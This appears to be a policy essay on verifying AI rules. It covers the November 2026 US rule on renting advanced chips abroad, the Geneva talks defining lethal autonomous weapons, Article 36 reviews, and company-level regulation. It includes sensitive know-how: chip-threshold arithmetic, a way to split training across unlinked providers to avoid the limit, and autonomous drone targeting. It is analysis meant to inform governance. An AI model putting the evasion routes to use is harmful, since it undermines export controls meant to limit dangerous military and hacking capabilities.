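Accounting for every copy of a model is harder than monitoring the known ones, because the developer of a closed model can log each request to the copies it runs but has no record of how an unknown copy is used. The report's most promising answer is to keep the weights in a single, highly secure data centre and monitor it closely. Inspectors would then depend on the developer to prevent theft of the weights, and no leading developer has publicly shown that it can protect them from a determined state.

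The first condition can't be met once a model's weights are published, because nobody can list the private copies. A rule on how people use Kimi K3 could cover the companies that offer it to customers, but inspectors couldn't account for every copy.

Baker and colleagues think only two of their layers, chip security features and network taps, might be able to verify rules on small-scale use of frontier models. A few servers would fall within the sensors' margin of error, and the people running them might be too few for whistleblower programmes to work. A hacking operation may need only one server.

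### How much doubt a state will accept

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Neither side could always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake using instruments, so they discussed inspections of suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept and how much foreign access to its territory it would allow to reduce that doubt. Daley points out that neither number came from science. The two governments did not agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

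AI negotiators would face a similar choice over the 2,000 unexplained chips in the example above. They could accept the uncertainty or reduce it by giving inspectors detailed readings from every server. Those readings might also reveal how a laboratory organises its training, how often its chips fail and which buildings do military work. The inspecting state could store them and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley expects this to create a cycle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and politicians cite the doubt to demand more access.

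Some politicians may want talks on an AI treaty to fail. Opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that it was unverifiable because a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on the geology and on how well the country hid the digging, and the opponents assumed the conditions that most favoured a cheat. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same kind of argument about training spread over many sites, which is also possible but hard to do at the largest scale.

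Daley proposes two ways to slow the cycle. Monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from everything else they could reveal, and let the inspected state check what information leaves the building. Experts accepted by both sides should also test ways of cheating before negotiating positions become fixed, and publish how likely inspectors would be to catch each one. An international group of scientists spent two decades on this work for the nuclear test ban. AI negotiators would have far less time, because a training threshold can become outdated within a year or two.

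A state also has to decide how to respond to suspicious but inconclusive evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then inspecting the site more closely, allowing more intrusive methods and, in extreme cases, demanding that the data centre switch off its chips during the investigation. Switching off a large data centre is expensive, so inspectors who raised many false alarms would soon lose support.

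### Frontier models

Governments could begin with existing methods. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips, install cameras, read the power meters and interview staff, while intelligence agencies looked for undeclared sites. These methods would probably reveal a secret project with tens of thousands of chips, but would be much less reliable for one with 2,000. They would also show little about what a declared model had learned or could do.

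Such a treaty could warn the United States and China of each other's largest training runs, but it could not prevent others from gaining a particular ability for long. Baker and colleagues accept this, because each year the same ability takes less compute and the world has more chips. They see verification as a way to ensure that governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build models like them. Because open-weight models soon catch up with the best closed ones at hacking, a treaty would cause little delay unless it also covered the publication of weights.

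### Onboard models

Inspectors can't detect the training of a drone's targeting model, because one chip can do it in less than a day. Baker and colleagues exclude such small models from their scope. They mention a possible rule limiting frontier models built for military purposes, but add that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

Hash checks could still be useful in peacetime, when an army or exporter wants to show that a batch of weapons carries software that has passed a test. A country buying 500 drones could confirm that each contains the version it approved. These checks depend on the owner's cooperation. They would not restrain an army at war, which could change the software within seconds and would have good reason to keep inspectors out of its depots.

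Wreckage is the only evidence investigators can get without the army's consent. They may be able to use unencrypted files, like those on the Zaporizhzhia drone, to establish what a weapon could recognise and whether it chose its own target, though only after the attack. But if an army encrypts its models to stop an enemy from copying them, investigators can't read them either.

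## Which limits do not depend on tracking models?

Governments can also regulate the chips that run a model, the people who use it and the company that makes it. Officials can enforce such rules without finding every copy of the model or reconstructing its training.

### The November 2026 chip rule

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department brought into force an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public can still comment. The rule removed the Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for model weights and added a control on data centres. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing to companies that are based in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese group therefore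 can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Officials decide applications case by case.

Chinese companies that couldn't import restricted chips had been able to rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as aligning controls on remote access with those on shipping chips.

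Morrison Foerster puts the line for "significant" computing at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the size of the numbers it handles:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An Nvidia H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 of these chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, they could do 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in three months but would need more than a year to reach 10^25. If training efficiency has improved sixfold a year, a customer just under the limit could still train for about four months and match a model that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2025.

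Data centres have to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. A centre that bought its chips to serve European companies needs a licence if it later supplies a Chinese company above the limit, even if it acquired the chips second-hand. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The 25 percent allowance that exempts some foreign-made goods from American rules doesn't apply. Recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

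The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers that belong to an American company are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. The rule gives chip designers in some countries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a foreign factory isn't a restricted AI chip. The department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips.

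The bureau returned to controlling hardware partly because officials can count chips but not copies of a file. The rule also avoids the legal question raised by Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Export law already treats a change in how a foreign owner uses controlled goods as a transfer that may need a licence, so the department can regulate a data centre's new customer without arguing that renting out a computer is an export.

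The licence requirement can slow a Chinese developer that trains its own model from scratch, which no control on American weights could do. The bureau wants to hinder the training and running of models that could help with weapons, espionage or disinformation, and it doesn't have to know which model a customer is working on. The drawback is that a Chinese company training a harmless weather model faces the same requirement as one training a model for the army.

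The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" centres that share work as one. A company might rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers and join them with its own training software, as the makers of INTELLECT-1 did on a small scale. It is unclear whether the centres would then count as linked. Morrison Foerster calls the way the rule adds up sites a key issue for companies to raise in their comments. Licences for foreign data centres do not apply to Chinese-made chips or to American chips already in China.

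### Why chip controls hardly touch drones

The Jetson Orin in the Zaporizhzhia drone has about a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200. Its TPP is roughly 1,100, below the 1,600 at which the American chip controls of October 2023 start. A drone needs only one Orin, while a data centre would need more than 10,000 to reach the new limit.

Lowering the export-control threshold would bring civilian robots under control. Limits on data centres don't stop a workshop from fine-tuning a detection model on one rented chip. Sanctions on distributors can make processors more expensive and delay deliveries, which matters more to an army that buys 50,000 than to a workshop that buys 50.

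### What countries agreed in Geneva

A rule about how a weapon is used applies regardless of its chip or where its model came from. The main talks on such rules for autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states later added a ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

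On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, the parties agreed to begin the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them.

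JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That majority doesn't include all the countries whose agreement would matter most on a battlefield.

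Russia had explained its position in more detail at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain also wanted to keep the talks there and preserve the consensus. Austria warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. The November decision goes further than discussion, but states could still produce a document that forbids nothing new.

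### Defining a weapon by what it can do

The experts had already agreed on a definition. *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system can meet this definition even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

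The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair said on the record before the adoption that the group understood the definition to cover systems based on what they can do, regardless of their designers' intentions or their main function. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

Unlike the "specially designed" test in export law, the Geneva definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its parts were built for. A company can't escape the definition by saying it built its detector to count destroyed tanks in news photographs if the drone carrying it can select and attack targets. The definition also doesn't depend on training compute, the number of weights or the origin of the data, so it applies whether the drone runs a 50-megabyte model or a large one.

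The chair also explained that the definition excludes a weapon if soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation for it to attack, because that is a specific group of targets. The definition covers a system if soldiers give it only a category, such as tanks, and it determines which objects to attack. It would therefore probably exclude a Shrike whose pilot marks one vehicle in the camera image, provided the Shrike's software can do no more than that, but would cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose software chose the target.

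A software update could change overnight whether the definition covers the Shrike. The chair didn't say whether a capability counts if the army has switched it off in the settings. If it does, the definition may cover many drones that armies use only under a pilot's control. If it doesn't, an army can comply on the day of an inspection and change the setting later.

In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the definition in the July draft of the report "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. A definition doesn't prohibit anything by itself, but the agreed elements also call for human judgement and control, an understanding of the weapon's likely effects, measures to reduce risk throughout its life and clear responsibility for its use. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last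 minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise found that the report left out some of the progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it doesn't require constant human control at every phase, or the sharing of source code or training data. If other states read the text the same way, foreign inspectors will have to judge compliance mostly from a weapon's behaviour, its wreckage and whatever the army chooses to show them. The convention has no inspectorate that could demand more.

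### Legal reviews of new weapons

A state's own lawyers can ask for much more than foreign inspectors can. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, China and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States and Türkiye are not, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy, and Türkiye told the Geneva meeting that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

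These reviews usually take place while an army is buying the weapon. The army also decides at this stage which tasks to leave to people and which to the machine, according to an event notice from the Stockholm institute SIPRI on a conference page by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

An Article 36 review leads to questions about training data, though the article doesn't mention it. Soldiers must be able to direct a weapon at military targets, and whether a detector allows this depends on what it was trained on and where the army will use it. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian lorries for them. On a road with 20 military trucks and 980 civilian lorries, it would flag 19 trucks and 49 lorries, so 72 percent of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. The same detector would make none of these mistakes on a stretch of the front with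 no civilian traffic.

A reviewer would therefore want to know whether the training images included civilian vehicles, winter weather, smoke and local makes of lorry, and who labelled them. The reviewer would also want a test on fresh images from the area where the army plans to use the drone. Good training records are useful here because the reviewer works for the same government as the developer and can see the images, so secrecy is much less of an obstacle than it is when rivals try to verify each other's records.

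Updates are harder to review. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapon reviews says a weapon needs a new review if someone modifies it after it has passed. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but a full legal review of each new version would be too slow for teams that retrain their detectors every week. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons partly addresses this by requiring further testing after changes, including checks that an update hasn't damaged safety features. Its AI principles also call for data sources that officials can audit.

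A quick test of each update needn't be a great burden. If a detector makes no false alarms on 300 randomly chosen civilian vehicles, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of false alarms is below 1 percent, because

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

An army could run such a test automatically and call in lawyers when an update adds a new kind of target or the drones move to a new environment. The 300 pictures would have to be new and typical of where the drones will fly, so someone at the front would need to arrange for them.

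Reviews can do part of what treaty inspection has failed to do, because they can examine the software before an attack. But the army reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so its enemy has no reason to trust the result. A government determined to have a weapon can also appoint lawyers who will approve it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier models. The law would apply to developers that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would cover perhaps five to ten American firms.

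Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of what goes wrong otherwise is SB 1047, a California bill that set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, to which legislators later added a training cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, which improved through reinforcement learning and longer thinking. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many frontier models at programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

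They also ask how officials should count compute when models help design their successors. Suppose a company's covered model discovers a better design, which the company uses to train an equally capable model with a hundredth of the compute. The new model is below the threshold, though it wouldn't exist without the old one. If the new model then finds a third design, lawmakers have to decide how many generations of successors the law covers. A law that covers the company avoids this question because all three models belong to the same developer.

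Such a law could also impose duties not tied to a particular model, such as protecting research secrets and watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. It could apply during training, when dangerous abilities are likely to appear and a model is hardest to assess. Governments already supervise banks and insurers this way because their products change too quickly to write a separate rule for each.

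The argument has become stronger since Ball and Ramakrishnan made it. The SB 1047 threshold would have missed most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, whereas a spending test would have covered them all. Spending is only a proxy for danger, and a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a frontier model could fall below the spending threshold. But a company's accounts are easier to audit than the history of a training run, and regulators could count affiliated companies together to stop a developer from splitting itself up to avoid the test.

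Regulation designed for companies works badly when the developer is an army. The army's spending may be secret, and its regulator belongs to the same state. Legislators could appoint an inspector with a security clearance, as they do for intelligence agencies, but this would reassure their own citizens more than a rival government. If a contractor adapts a commercial frontier model, the law would cover the original developer but perhaps not the contractor or the officers who use the adapted model.

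If the law applied to companies that spend $500 million a year, it would not cover a ten-person workshop with a budget of $1 million, even if the workshop's detector steered thousands of drones. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow systems such as image classifiers out of their proposal, so this is a limit on its scope more than a flaw.

Governments could also regulate companies through arms law. American manufacturers of listed weapons, whatever their size, have to register with the State Department even if they never export. A government could attach duties to that registration, such as testing each software update and keeping a copy of every version sold. This could work for a supplier like Auterion, but it would do little about soldiers who fine-tune a free detector near the front.

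### A frontier model and a cheap drone compared

Suppose an American company has a closed model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, and criminals and foreign intelligence services want to use it. Below, a "strong" control is one that would stop much of the misuse as long as the model stays closed and no open-weight model matches it.

| Control on | Strength | What it catches | What it misses | Who can check |
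|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Moderate | Large training runs and services with many users | One attack from a rented server; chips already sold | Exporters, data centres and intelligence agencies |
| Weights | Strong until the first leak | Transfers abroad and most attempts at theft | Every copy after a leak; models that rivals train themselves | The developer and security auditors |
| Data | Weak | Training on listed secret material | Hacking skill learned from ordinary code | Officials with access to the developer's records |
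| Access | Strong | Suspicious customers, whom the company can cut off | False identities; people with another capable model | The developer, from its logs |
| Developers | Strong at home | All the company's models, including unreleased ones | Foreign companies and armies | The national regulator |
| Use | Moderate | Attackers whom investigators can identify | Attackers whom nobody can trace or whose government protects them | Police, victims and intelligence agencies, usually afterwards |

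Controls on weights, access and developers support one another. A regulator can require a developer to protect its weights, and as long as the weights are secure, the developer can see who uses the model and refuse customers. These controls lose much of their value once an equally capable open-weight model appears. For hacking, that has recently taken four to seven months. Chip controls, laws against hacking and patches for vulnerable software still help after such a model appears.

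Suppose a workshop of ten people fine-tunes a free detector on 5,000 labelled images and installs it in cheap drones for an army at war. The drones find and attack vehicles without a pilot.

| Control on | Strength | What it catches | What it misses | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Weak | Bulk orders from official distributors | Resold processors and hobbyists' computers | Distributors and customs officers |
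| Weights | Weak | Exports by known arms companies | Free detectors, private copies and models taken from wreckage | Export officials; the army for its own stock |
| Data | Weak, except for rare images | Transfers of classified thermal or radar images | Footage that the army films itself | Whoever owns the data |
| Access | Very weak | Updates that a supplier can withhold | Any drone that already has its software | The supplier |
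| Developers | Moderate for large suppliers, weak for workshops | Companies with contracts and licences to lose | The workshop in this example, and the army itself | The supplier's government |
| Use | Moderate if the army cooperates | Unlawful attacks, whoever made the model | Attacks that leave no evidence; armies that reject the rule | The army's lawyers beforehand; investigators afterwards |

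Only the rule on use covers every version of the drone, whatever its processor, ancestry or maker. It also depends the most on the army's willingness to obey. An allied government that supplies drones or money has some influence because it can make deliveries conditional on legal reviews and tests of each update. It has no such influence over the enemy's drones, and if those attack without a pilot, the army it supplies will want its own drones to do the same.
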